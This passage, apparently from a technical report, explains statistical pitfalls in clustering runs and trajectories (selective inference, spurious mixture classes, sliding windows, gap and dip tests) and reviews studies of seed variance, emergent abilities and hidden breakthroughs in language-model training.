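Holding back half the data doesn't solve the problem by itself. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, simulated 2,000 datasets without groups, clustered one half of each, assigned the other half to those clusters, and tested for differences in the second half only. The ordinary test still found differences far too often. In the median example, an analyst could find the cut with 50 runs and apply it to the other 50, and t would still be about 9, because each new run's own score still determines which side of the cut it falls on.

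Gao and colleagues propose a correction called selective inference. The ordinary p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true means are equal. The selective p-value is the same probability calculated only over datasets that would have produced the same clusters. In principle, one slides the two clusters closer together or further apart, reruns the algorithm, and records the set S of distances at which it still returns them. If d is the observed distance between the cluster means and D is the distance that chance would produce, then

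p = P(D ≥ d and D is in S) / P(D is in S)

In the median example, the two middle scores are typically about 0.025 apart. If the halves move closer together by more than that, some scores cross over and the median split changes. S therefore contains every distance above d − 0.025. The chance of a distance of at least d is about 1.5 × 10^−15, and the chance of one of at least d − 0.025 is about 4 × 10^−15. Their ratio, p, is 0.37, so there is no evidence of two groups. If the gap in the middle were 0.2 instead, p would be about 0.0005. The evidence here comes almost entirely from the gap between the halves, not from the distance between their means.

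On real data, the selective test removes false findings but also misses true ones. Gao and colleagues divided 600 immune cells of a single type into three clusters. The ordinary test gave p-values below 10^−307 for every pair, and the selective test gave 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When the cells were of three types, all the selective p-values were below 10^−27. The researchers also clustered 107 penguins by bill and flipper length. For two clusters of the same species, the ordinary p-value was 0.004 and the selective one 0.59. But three pairs of clusters containing different species had selective p-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71, although the difference was clear on a chart. In those cases, a small change in the distance between the clusters would have made the algorithm draw them differently.

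The method assumes that observations are independent and normally distributed with a known variance. Analysts rarely know the variance, and *Selective inference for clustering with unknown variance* (2023) addresses the case where it is unknown. Overestimating the variance is safe in large samples but reduces statistical power. For trajectories, the analyst also has to supply the correlations between time steps. Runs that share a grader violate the independence assumption.

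Even a valid rejection shows only that the two clusters have different true means. Suppose the runs have stable differences in ability that vary continuously, and the test's variance includes only measurement noise. The upper half really is better on average, and with enough data the test will detect this, even though the runs don't fall into two distinct kinds.

### One skewed population can look like two

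Mixture models that sort trajectories into groups, often called classes, have a related problem. Bauer and Curran showed in 2003 that the standard criteria for choosing the number of classes favour two or more even when the trajectories come from one population with skewed variation.

A simple case shows why. Suppose an agent has the same chance of finishing its task in every minute, however long it has already worked, and takes an hour on average. Its finishing times follow an exponential distribution, with many short runs and a long tail of slow ones. An analyst with 200 such runs compares one normal distribution with a mixture of two, using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

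BIC = (number of parameters) × ln n − 2 ln L

Here n is the number of runs and L is the probability of the data under the fitted model. The analyst chooses the model with the lowest BIC. A second class adds three parameters (a mean, a standard deviation and a share), which raise the BIC by 3 × ln 200, or about 16 points. But a mixture of one class with 78% of the runs (mean 0.57 hours, standard deviation 0.41) and another with 22% (mean 2.5 hours, standard deviation 1) raises 2 ln L by at least 64 points on average, so its BIC is at least 48 points lower than that of a single class. The analyst would report a fast type and a slow type of run, even though a single process produced them all and the second bell curve only fits the tail that one symmetrical curve misses.

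More data won't correct this, because the gain grows in proportion to the number of runs while the penalty grows only with its logarithm. Liu (2011), in *Using Latent Profile Models and Unstructured Growth Mixture Models*, notes that choosing the number of classes is already hard and becomes harder when the model's assumptions are wrong.

In *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling*, Muthén replied to Bauer and Curran with newer statistical tests for multiple classes and principles for checking classes against outside facts. In his example, being in a class of pupils whose mathematics develops poorly between grades 7 and 10 predicts dropping out of high school. This is better evidence of a real group than a good fit, because the dropout data are separate from the mathematics scores. Still, a continuous measure of progress in mathematics might predict dropping out just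 as well, in which case the classes would add nothing.

Another reply is that classes don't have to be real kinds. *Extracting Spurious Latent Classes in Growth Mixture Modeling With Nonnormal Errors* distinguishes two uses of these models, finding subgroups and approximating an oddly shaped distribution, and warns that researchers often apply the same fit statistics to both. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) describe the second use as replacing a smooth distribution with a few points. Each class's mean gives a point's position, and the class's share gives the point's height. They add that researchers often want to read the classes as literal subpopulations anyway.

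In the finishing-time example, 1.8% of runs take longer than four hours. The two-class model predicts 1.5% and a single normal distribution predicts 0.1%, so somebody planning capacity should use the two classes. But an engineer who searches the logs for what makes the slow class slow will find nothing. *Observations on the Use of Growth Mixture Models in Psychological Research* (Bauer, 2008) similarly grants that such an approximation can be useful but argues that in many applications there are probably no distinct types to find.

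### Windows cut from one long record

An analyst may have only one long series, such as a month of error rates from one server, and want to find recurring patterns in it. A common method is to slide a window of length w along the series one step at a time and cluster the overlapping pieces. A series of m points yields m − w + 1 pieces.

Keogh and Lin called the results of clustering windows of a time series meaningless. When they ran k-means repeatedly on the windows of one series, the cluster centres from different runs differed about as much from each other as from the centres for an unrelated series. The centres were often smooth waves that resembled nothing in the data.

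Overlapping windows constrain the k-means centres, whatever patterns the series contains. For example, the series 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 has six windows of length 3 (123, 231, 312, 123, 231 and 312), and their average is 2 at every position. In any long series, nearly every value appears at every position in some window, so the average of all the windows is almost a flat line. The k-means centres, weighted by cluster size, always average to that same line. If one centre rises in the middle, others must dip there, whether or not the series contains such a dip.

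Alexeev, Luo and colleagues (2025) show in *On the clustering behavior of sliding windows* that the outcome depends on window length. Short windows produce flat cluster centres. When they cut 10,590 days of Apple's log share price into 100-day windows and asked for ten clusters, all ten centres were nearly constant. The clusters therefore grouped the windows by price level and showed no typical price movements.

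Waves appear when the series has a strong cycle the same length as the window. Each window is then roughly a shifted copy of every other, so shifting all the cluster centres gives an equally good clustering. The algorithm's random start decides which one it returns. Server logs with a daily cycle, cut into 24-hour windows starting at every hour, would have this problem. Idé had already derived the waves mathematically in *Theoretical basis for subsequence time-series clustering* (2006).

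When the windows cover much of the series, the clusters tend to be consecutive stretches of time. For a random walk with steps of variance 1, the expected squared distance between two windows of length w that start s steps apart is w × s, so windows closer in time are more similar on average. Alexeev and colleagues prove that the expected k-means error is lowest when such a series is cut into equal intervals. Someone who clustered long windows of a training curve into three groups could therefore report early, middle and late phases of training, even though a random walk would give much the same phases.

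*MDL-based time series clustering* (Rakthanmanon, Keogh and colleagues, 2012) reports that researchers had already proposed at least a dozen repairs, and that the most cited one gave wrong results on a fairly simple problem even after its inventors had tuned it. *Useful Clustering Outcomes from Meaningful Time Series Clustering* (Chen, 2007) restricts the clusters to the region of possible windows that the series visits. On 12 datasets, this produced centres that kept the character of the series they came from.

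Rakthanmanon and colleagues argue that the mistake is to cluster every window. Most of the datasets they had examined consisted mainly of transitions or drift in which nothing recognisable happened. Their method treats a set of windows as a cluster only if storing one typical pattern plus each window's differences from it takes fewer bits than storing the windows separately. It leaves the remaining windows unclustered. For one noisy straight line of 250 points, storing the line and the differences takes about 644 bits instead of 1,822.

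None of this affects the clustering of whole trajectories from separate runs, because each value then appears in only one position.

### Tests for more than one group

The simplest check looks for two peaks in a single score. Hartigan's dip test compares the share of runs at or below each score with the closest curve that a one-peaked distribution could produce. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. It approaches 0 for a large one-peaked sample and can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when half the runs have one score and half another. To get a p-value, the analyst usually compares the dip with those of samples drawn from a uniform distribution. (Researchers have applied the test to training runs that differ only in their seed.)

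Real groups can be too close together to produce two peaks. Two normal groups of equal size and spread merge into one peak when their means are less than two standard deviations apart, so the dip test can't find them however much data there is. A single group can also produce two peaks. If ability follows one wide bell curve, and the chance of success rises with ability along an S-shaped curve from near 0 to near 1, the success rates can pile up at both ends. The analyst also has to choose the score beforehand, since testing a direction that the clustering found would be circular again.

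The gap statistic helps to choose the number of clusters. Adding clusters always lowers the best achievable sum of squared errors (SSE), so the question is whether it falls by more than it would without groups. For each number of clusters k,

gap(k) = average of ln SSE for data without groups − ln SSE for the real data

The data without groups usually come from a uniform distribution over the same range as the real data. The analyst takes the smallest number of clusters, k, whose gap is at least as large as the gap for k + 1, allowing for simulation error. For large samples of a single score, going from one cluster to two gives the following.

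| Population | SSE falls by a factor of | Change in gap | Clusters chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| One bell curve | 2.8 | −0.4 | 1 |
| The exponential finishing times | 2.8 | −0.3 | 1 |
| Two groups at 10% and 90%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points | 65 | +2.8 | 2 or more |

The gap statistic gives the right number of groups for the finishing times, where BIC failed. BIC selects how many components of an assumed shape improve the fit enough to justify their added parameters. That count equals the number of real groups only if real groups have that shape.

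But the gap statistic can fail badly on trajectories. Suppose the runs are unrelated random walks of 100 steps. Most of the variation between them lies in one direction, roughly how far each has drifted, and splitting a large set of walks along that direction halves the SSE. Uniform data with the same range at each step have no such direction, and splitting them lowers the SSE by less than 2%. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the walks form at least two groups. A version of the method that aligns the uniform data with the main directions of the real data reduces this problem.

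A more general remedy is to simulate runs that have no groups but the same autocorrelation as the real ones. The analyst fits a one-group model to the runs, simulates a few hundred sets from it, and applies the whole procedure to each set, including the scaling, the distance and the choice of k. If 10 of 999 simulated sets separate at least as clearly as the real one, the p-value is 11/1,000. In the median example, this procedure would give t-values mostly between 11 and 15, so a t of 13 would not be evidence of real groups. Two real groups of 50 runs each, with means of 10% and 90% and standard deviations of 5 points, would give a t of about 80.

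Denton's *Density-based Clustering of Time Series Subsequences* applies this idea to sliding windows. Even a random walk produces some shapes more often than others once the windows are on a common scale. The method therefore weights the windows so that random walks with the same tendency to keep rising or falling would show no clusters, then looks for shapes that are still unusually common.

Such a comparison rules out only the model the analyst simulated. If the real runs are skewed and the simulated ones are normally distributed, the skew alone can make the real runs stand out. The simulation should therefore include every ordinary feature the analyst knows about, such as skew, a common trend and shared outages. Rubinov recommends that neuroscientists likewise build established facts into a benchmark model and claim a discovery only if the data depart from it.

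Stability is another common check. The analyst draws random subsets of the runs, clusters each subset, and measures how often two runs grouped together in one clustering are also grouped together in another. If the clusters change between subsets, they are not a sound basis for any claim about groups. For example, k-means can split a round cloud of points equally well in any direction, so different subsets give different splits.

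Stable clusters can still be artificial. If you draw two separate samples of 100 scores from one normal distribution and split at each sample's median, the two splits will put about 94% of further runs in the same half. With 10,000 scores in each sample, the figure rises to over 99%. The scores form one group, and the split is stable only because the median is easy to estimate. Resampling whole runs, or whole sets of related runs, is also important because near-duplicate records make any clustering look stable.

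### Predicting what the clustering hasn't seen

An algorithm that minimises the distances within clusters will produce clusters that look well separated, so some separation on the old runs is guaranteed. A prediction about new runs is a better test because it can fail. New runs also test the analyst's choices. An analyst who tries five distance measures and ten values of k, the number of clusters, and keeps the most striking result can't easily correct a p-value for that search. Testing the chosen rule on runs made afterwards avoids this problem, because the rule can't have been chosen for how well it fits them.

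The prediction has to be about something other than the values used to assign the new runs to clusters. Otherwise it repeats the error that Gao and colleagues found with split data. One can assign each new run to a cluster by its behaviour on half of the items and predict its score on the other half, or assign an agent's attempt by its first 20 steps and predict whether it succeeds. If the original clusters came from noise, and the noise in the two halves is independent, the prediction will do no better than chance.

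Success shows that the runs have lasting differences, but they may differ only in degree. To look for separate groups, the analyst can compare how well the cluster label and the continuous score predict later results. Suppose the scores on the two halves of a test have a correlation of 0.8. A straight-line prediction from the first score then explains 64% of the variance in the second. If ability follows a single bell curve, a label for whether a run's first score was above or below the median explains only 41%, because it discards the differences among runs with the same label. If the runs instead form two equal groups and everything else is noise, the label explains about 73%, because it discards mostly noise.

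The comparison should also include known labels, such as the task. Clusters of agent logs may just reflect the task, so the analyst can check whether knowing the cluster improves predictions among attempts at the same task. If the claim extends to other weeks, servers or graders, new runs should come from those too, because a fault in one grader can create the clusters and also make the predictions succeed.

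Prediction doesn't identify what causes a group, but a developer can sometimes test a suspected cause directly. If one cluster of failures seems to come from a broken tool, the developer can repair the tool for a random half of new attempts. If the tool is the cause, that kind of failure should become rarer in that half, while other kinds stay about as common as before.

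## What do training averages hide across random seeds and within one run?

Training runs that differ only in their seed suit these tests well, because any difference between their results comes from chance. But few developers can afford to train a large model more than once, so most scaling curves, which plot performance against a model's size or the amount of its training, use only one run for each point.

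In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) used small models, which made it practical to train with hundreds of seeds. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on two tasks and tested them on longer problems than any in the training data. For addition, they trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each model size. For counting from one number to another, they trained on sequences of length up to 30 and tested on length 60, with 250 seeds for each size.

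The smallest addition models all failed the test. At many of the larger sizes, accuracy was bimodal across runs with the same settings. Some runs mostly failed, and others mostly succeeded.

### The chance of success and the quality of successful runs

The mean over such runs combines several quantities. Let s be the share of runs that succeed, q the mean accuracy of those runs, and f the mean accuracy of the runs that fail. Then

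mean accuracy = s × q + (1 − s) × f

The mean can rise because more runs succeed or because the successful runs get better. In the following invented example, successful runs always score 90% and failed runs always score 0%, so only the chance of success changes.

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Mean accuracy | Most common accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| Medium | 40% | 36% | 0% |
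| Large | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| Very large | 80% | 72% | 90% |

The mean climbs steadily with model size, but a developer who trains one model of each size has a 54% chance of seeing a single sudden jump, which could come at any of the three steps up in size. There is a 39% chance that the curve falls at least once, and an 8% chance that it is flat.

The addition models behaved similarly. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain network width or depth, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the mean accuracy of those runs both rose gradually. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where highly successful runs suddenly appeared. Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum capacity for the task. Because the most common accuracy jumped only at larger sizes, a developer with one run per size would probably overestimate how large a model has to be. If 5% of runs succeed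 at some size, a developer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

In the counting task, mean accuracy first fell and then rose as the researchers made the networks wider at a fixed depth. But the mean accuracy of successful runs, here those above 50%, rose throughout. The overall mean fell at first because fewer of the wider networks learned to count. Someone who saw only that mean would wrongly conclude that the wider networks that did learn were worse at counting.

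The choice of 20% and 50% as thresholds hardly matters when the two peaks are far apart. But when many runs lie between the peaks, different thresholds would change how much of the improvement is attributed to the chance of success and how much to its quality.

### Are sudden abilities real?

These results bear on a dispute about emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. On one view, a model becomes able to learn certain things only at a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued instead that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a 40-digit answer right with the same probability, independently of the others, and only a fully correct answer passes. At 90% accuracy per digit, the model passes 1.5% of the time. At 95% it passes 13% of the time, and at 99% it passes 67% of the time. Steady improvement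 in per-digit accuracy then looks like a sudden jump in ability. By their own count, though, 8% of the datasets with the most sudden jumps in a large benchmark collection still had jumps under smoother measures.

If strict scoring caused the two peaks in the addition runs, the peaks should merge under a measure without a pass mark. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token. For each problem they took the highest loss on any token of the answer, and they averaged these values over problems. The addition runs still formed two peaks. In the counting runs, the peak of failed runs was more spread out but still visible at the sizes where accuracy had been most clearly split.

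This means the pass mark can't be the whole explanation. The scale could still have some effect, because a continuous measure that is steep in the middle can also turn one broad spread of ability into two peaks. Still, the results are awkward for both sides of the dispute. Runs of the same size do differ in what they have learned, which a mirage would not produce, but a single-run curve may jump at a different size from the one at which the ability becomes possible.

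### Restarting part of a language model

Training a real language model hundreds of times was too expensive, so the researchers reset only part of one. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random numbers. They then trained the whole model further on different mixes of news text and training questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark that Wu and Lo used. They repeated this 80 times for each mix, using different random numbers each time.

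When 5% of the data came from MMLU, most runs scored close to 0%. At 10%, some runs scored near 0% and the others scored 25% or above. From around 20% upwards, all 80 runs scored about 25% or more. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a run near 0% was not giving valid answers. The split at 10% therefore mostly reflects whether a run had learned the answer format. Only the runs clearly above 25% had also recovered some knowledge.

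The split also appeared in the loss, where Hartigan's dip test rejected a single peak for the 10% mix (p < 0.001). With 5% MMLU data, the loss separated groups of runs that all had accuracy near zero. But the ordinary training loss had one smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so a developer who monitored only that curve would have seen no sign that the runs differed.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored around 25% or above in every run with the 10% mix. Zhao and colleagues treat this as an effect of size, but the larger model also went through the data five times and the smaller one only twice. It is also unclear how many times they trained the larger model, because the main text gives 80 runs per mix and an appendix gives 20. With 20 runs, there would be a 12% chance of seeing no failures even if one run in ten fails on average.

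These partial restarts show that a language model's training can split in this way, but not how often it does in full pretraining, in which a model learns from scratch on a huge body of text. All 80 runs took their lower layers from one pretrained model, so they show how differently a damaged model can relearn a task. In full pretraining, every layer starts from random numbers and training lasts far longer, which could make the outcomes more or less varied. A tenth of the data also came from the benchmark's training set, a far larger share than ordinary web text would contain.

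A third experiment did train models from scratch, though again small ones. The models had to turn statements into questions, and the training questions fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a shortcut, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front. On the test, a model that always follows the correct rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the shortcut scores 0%. With a training mix that mostly favoured the correct rule, the scores of three-layer models formed a single peak around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models differed more from one another because each applied its rule more consistently.

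This task also complicates the claim that the chance of success changes gradually. When the share of sentences favouring the correct rule reached 10%, the mean over 80 seeds jumped from near 0% to about 80%. The change may have been gradual between the mixes the researchers tested, but their data can't show that.

### What repeated pretraining has found

Full pretraining looks steadier in most studies, at least in its average scores. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, changing only the seed for the starting weights. The standard deviation between seeds, averaged over training, was 0.21 points on HellaSwag (a test of choosing sensible endings), 0.57 on MMLU and 2.15 on COPA, which has only 100 questions.

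Madaan and colleagues report that the variation between seeds is generally well below the 95% confidence interval calculated from a single run. But they compare one standard deviation with a margin of 1.96 standard errors. Compared with one standard error, the variation is smaller on nine of their fourteen measures and larger on five. On MMLU, the standard deviation between seeds is 0.57 and the standard error is 0.37. All ten models answered the same questions, so independent luck on each question can't produce a standard deviation above 0.37. The answers within a run must have shifted together, for example because some models chose a particular answer letter more often.

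The study can't show whether the seeds diverge on MMLU, where a divergence would be most interesting, because the ten models averaged only 25.9% after 210 billion tokens, about the same as guessing. A separate 13-billion-parameter model jumped suddenly at around 800 billion tokens, on both accuracy and a continuous measure. The researchers trained that model only once, so nobody knows whether other seeds would have jumped at the same point.

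van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, covered more runs at smaller sizes. They trained nine new copies of Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which with the originals gives ten seeds per size. They conclude that training is largely stable. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in their loss.

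The researchers' rule flags a run as an outlier if it is more than 2 standard deviations from the mean of its ten seeds. This works for a single outlier but can miss a group. If two of the ten runs fail equally badly and the other eight agree, each failure is at most 2 standard deviations from the mean, because the failures increase the standard deviation. With three failures, the distance is about 1.5 standard deviations. The researchers also looked for outliers in the loss and in the weights and found the same two runs, which is better evidence. But two failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

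Stable accuracy also hid a good deal of disagreement over individual answers. On two science tests, van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two seeds chose the same option, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ stayed near 0.5 from about step 10,000 until the end of training. With four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means two models gave the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. They could have nearly identical scores and still give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

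*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models' predictions became much more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again. Small models never completed that last stage. Predictions converged more reliably for frequent words and function words such as "the" than for rare words and content words. An average over all tokens would therefore understate the disagreement about names and facts.

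Newer papers differ on how much seeds matter. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion parameters, each trained with a different seed, averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% over a set of tasks. The method under study raised those averages by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but it improved verbatim recall with only two of the seeds and slightly worsened it with the third. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when they saw the data in the same order. HellaSwag was one of the few stable benchmarks. Averaging over tasks probably explains part of the difference between the papers, since gains on one task can offset losses on another.

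Results can vary more in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an already trained model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a benchmark of about 1,000 questions had an estimated sampling error of ±3.4 points, and the variation between training seeds was roughly twice as large.

It is hard to tell which random choices cause the variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) used small models, with five runs for each condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the variances from the two sources added, the last figure would be about 0.0105, so perhaps any small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation. But five runs are too few to tell, because a standard deviation estimated from them is typically off by about a third.

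None of these pretraining studies contradicts the bimodal results from small models. They used too few seeds to find a rare kind of outcome, and they mostly measured averages over many items or loss on ordinary text, where even the split Qwen runs looked alike.

### Sorting the tokens of a single model

The loss curve of a single training run is also an average, taken over thousands or millions of tokens. Like the group's learning curve in the sorting task, it can be smooth even when the curves it averages are not.

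Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that all learning by language models might be like this. In their theory, a model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most useful skills first. Suppose skill number k matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by a fixed amount. After the first n skills, the loss that remains to be removed is proportional to

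Σ k^(−(α+1)) over all k > n, which is approximately n^(−α) / α

Total loss follows a smooth power law, even though networks learn each skill all at once. Researchers confirmed that this can happen by training networks on 500 artificial subtasks of unequal frequency. Loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the mean loss fell smoothly.

To look for such skills in a real model, Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by their gradients. A token's gradient lists how its loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights. If two tokens have similar gradients, the model may be using the same internal mechanism to predict both. They took 10,000 tokens that a Pythia model with 19 million parameters predicted confidently and correctly, measured the angle between every pair of gradients, and split the tokens into 400 clusters. Many clusters made sense to a reader, such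 as one that contained the next number in various numerical sequences. Most of the others contained repeated instances of a single token, which was usually predictable for the same reason each time.

The theory predicts how quickly the clusters should shrink from the most common skill to the rarest. On logarithmic scales, the predicted slope was −1.08 and the measured slope was −1.24. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the agreement only weakly supports the theory.

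A bigger difficulty is that most tokens don't behave as the simple theory assumes. When Michaud and colleagues compared models of increasing size, the loss on a typical token fell at several sizes instead of just one. They call such tokens polygenic, after traits that depend on many genes. Clustering puts each token in only one cluster, even though a polygenic token may depend on several skills. The researchers concede that learning may be gradual and that a sharp drop on a single token could be noise, since they had only one seed for each size. In the addition results, a jump between two sizes often reflected chance differences between seeds, which makes that concern more serious.

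### Splitting the loss by direction

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, divide each token's loss into parts to handle polygenic tokens, whose loss depends on more than one skill. Their method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), treats a model with 9.5 million weights as a point in a space with 9.5 million dimensions. Training moves the point, and each direction in the space is a particular combination of changes to the weights. If learning to carry a digit moves the model in one direction and learning to add digits moves it in another, POLCA can separate the two even when both lower the loss on the same token.

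The researchers first choose the directions by searching, at regular intervals during training, for the one in which the slope of the loss changes fastest, excluding those they already have. This direction is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, once the earlier directions are excluded. For the arithmetic model, they found one direction every 200 steps, 50 in all.

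The second step is to work out how much each direction contributed to each token's loss. Let b be a direction of length 1, g the gradient of the loss on one token, and Δθ the movement of the weights between two saved versions of the model. Then

change in loss along b ≈ (b · g) × (b · Δθ) + a correction for curvature

The first bracket is the slope of the token's loss in that direction, and the second is how far the weights moved along it. If the slope is −0.5 and the weights moved by 0.02, the movement lowered the loss by about 0.01. Adding up these changes from the start of training gives a projected loss curve for each pair of token and direction.

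Third, the researchers remove what looks like oscillation. They drop any direction along which the average projected loss rises over training. For each remaining direction, they also drop the tokens whose projected loss rises. In the arithmetic experiment, this second step excluded an average of 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens per direction.

Finally, HDBSCAN clusters the projected curves separately for each direction, so a token can belong to one cluster for adding digits and another for carrying. This is impossible when each token has a single curve.

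To date a breakthrough in a curve f, the method finds the time t with the largest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

This compares the change just after t with the change just before it. A cluster has a hidden breakthrough if the average of these times across its members is later than the point where the overall loss has flattened. In the arithmetic experiment, that point was step 1,000, and Δ was 100 steps.

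The definition is looser than its name suggests because it sets no minimum size, and even a curve of pure noise has a largest value somewhere. When applied as printed to a falling loss, the formula picks the end of a sudden drop, where the curve levels off, instead of the beginning.

### What the decomposed curves recovered

The arithmetic model learned to add pairs of three-digit numbers. When Kangaslahti and colleagues clustered the plain loss curves of the 5,000 answer tokens, the clusters largely matched digit position, because models learn the thousands, hundreds, tens and units at different times. The clusters did not separate tokens that involved a carry from those that didn't. Even in the best cluster, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, which is close to the share in an arbitrary set of tens and hundreds digits. When random numbers are added, a carry reaches the tens digit 45% of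 the time and the hundreds digit about 50% of the time.

In the best cluster from the projected curves, 97% of the tokens were carries. This cluster contained 74% of the carry tokens not discarded as outliers. The table compares the projection with other ways of splitting the loss.

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
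| Plain loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by single weights | 79% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with directions of high curvature | 97% | 35.5% |

The comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because plain loss gives one clustering while POLCA gives one for each direction, and the table shows the best cluster from all of them. The researchers also chose their clustering settings based on how well they worked on this task. But neither advantage can explain a cluster with 97% carries, because each cluster had to contain at least 150 tokens, and a set that large would almost never be so uniform by chance.

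Random directions find carries nearly as well, so splitting the loss at all seems to matter more for that purpose than choosing the directions carefully. But they find almost no late breakthroughs. This also gives some reassurance about the loose definition, since it shows that the formula doesn't flag every set of curves.

A hidden breakthrough doesn't necessarily mean the model has gained a new ability. Suppose one direction lowers a token's loss by 0.01 between two saved versions, and another raises it by 0.01. Both projected curves move, but the model predicts the token no better than before. The 50 directions also cover only a tiny part of the space, so their curves may not add up to the actual change in loss.

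Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tracked its loss on 12,600 tokens. Clustering the plain loss curves revealed little beyond the continuation of nouns that span several tokens. POLCA revealed more specific patterns, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along one direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the preceding noun moved the opposite way from the loss on similar-looking list items.

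Unlike with carrying, there was no known answer to check the clusters against. The researchers used a program to label the part of speech of each token and the three before it, and counted a cluster as interpretable if at most two labels covered 70% of its tokens. They then refined the descriptions by reading the ten examples nearest each cluster's centre. Of the 26 directions left after filtering, 22 had at least one interpretable cluster. This result is less impressive if arbitrary sets of tokens would often pass the same test, and common labels such as nouns and punctuation make it easier to pass. The ten most central examples also probably make a cluster look more uniform than it is. A stronger check would be to retrain the model from another seed and see whether the same clusters break through, and in the same order.

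### Following the weights instead of the loss

An older approach describes each saved version of a model by a few statistics of its weights, without using the tokens. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses 14 of them, such as the mean, the variance and the overall size of the weights, and fits a hidden Markov model to map the states that runs pass through. A hidden Markov model assumes that a system moves between a small number of unobserved states and that the next state depends only on the current one.

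Each task had 40 training runs, each with a different random seed. When small transformers learned modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113), the runs took different paths through the map. Some went straight from the first state to the one where the model solves new problems. Others passed through one or two additional states and arrived thousands of passes through the data later. In an image-classification task, all 40 runs took the same path.

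These differences came more from the training set-up than from the tasks. When Hu and colleagues removed two standard stabilising components from the image classifier, its runs also split into two paths. Runs on one path reached the target accuracy after about 3,500 steps on average, and runs on the other after about 7,300. When they put a stabilising component back into the addition model and adjusted its training, all runs took one path and learned about 30 times faster. So even if seeds hardly matter for one design, they may matter for another.

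The time runs spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variance in how long they took to learn modular addition. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, since a run that learns late must spend longer in the earlier states, and the researchers say they are not forecasting. A map without forks is also weak evidence of distinct phases. If the weights simply grow steadily, the method will still divide their growth into consecutive states, much as clustering divides a random walk into early, middle and late stretches.

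Van der Wal and colleagues applied the same method to their two outliers and found that both left the usual path through the states well before their benchmark scores fell. However, final performance could be forecast reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or 84% of the run. For the largest models, time spent in each state explained 99% of the differences in final scores, mainly because two of the ten runs were so unusual. At the smaller sizes, it explained between 3% and 75%. With ten runs and five states, random data would give about 44% on average.

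### What each method costs

The methods require very different records, and some of those records can't be recovered after training has finished.

| Method | Training runs | What to keep | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing outcomes across seeds | 80 to 250 per setting | Final scores and losses | The training itself |
| Clustering tokens by gradient | 1 | The finished model | 10,000 gradients with 19 million numbers each, and 50 million pairs to compare |
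| POLCA, arithmetic model | 1 | About 500 saved versions of the model | 2.5 million token gradients along 50 directions, plus the search for the directions |
| Hidden Markov model of weights | 40 per task | 14 numbers per saved version | Small, once the runs exist |

POLCA needs all the saved versions because a direction found late in training also has to be applied to the early steps. The small arithmetic model's versions, saved every 20 steps, take up about 19 gigabytes. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 500 versions would take up 200 terabytes. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that a less demanding way of choosing directions would make POLCA feasible for larger models with little loss of quality. Their results with random directions support this for finding carries but not for finding late breakthroughs.

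Plain loss curves for individual tokens need far fewer computing resources. Recording the loss on 5,000 tokens at 500 points in training produces 2.5 million numbers, whatever the size of the model. In the arithmetic experiment, those curves were enough to separate the digit positions but not the carries.

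## What do repeated runs of an agent evaluation show that its success rate does not?

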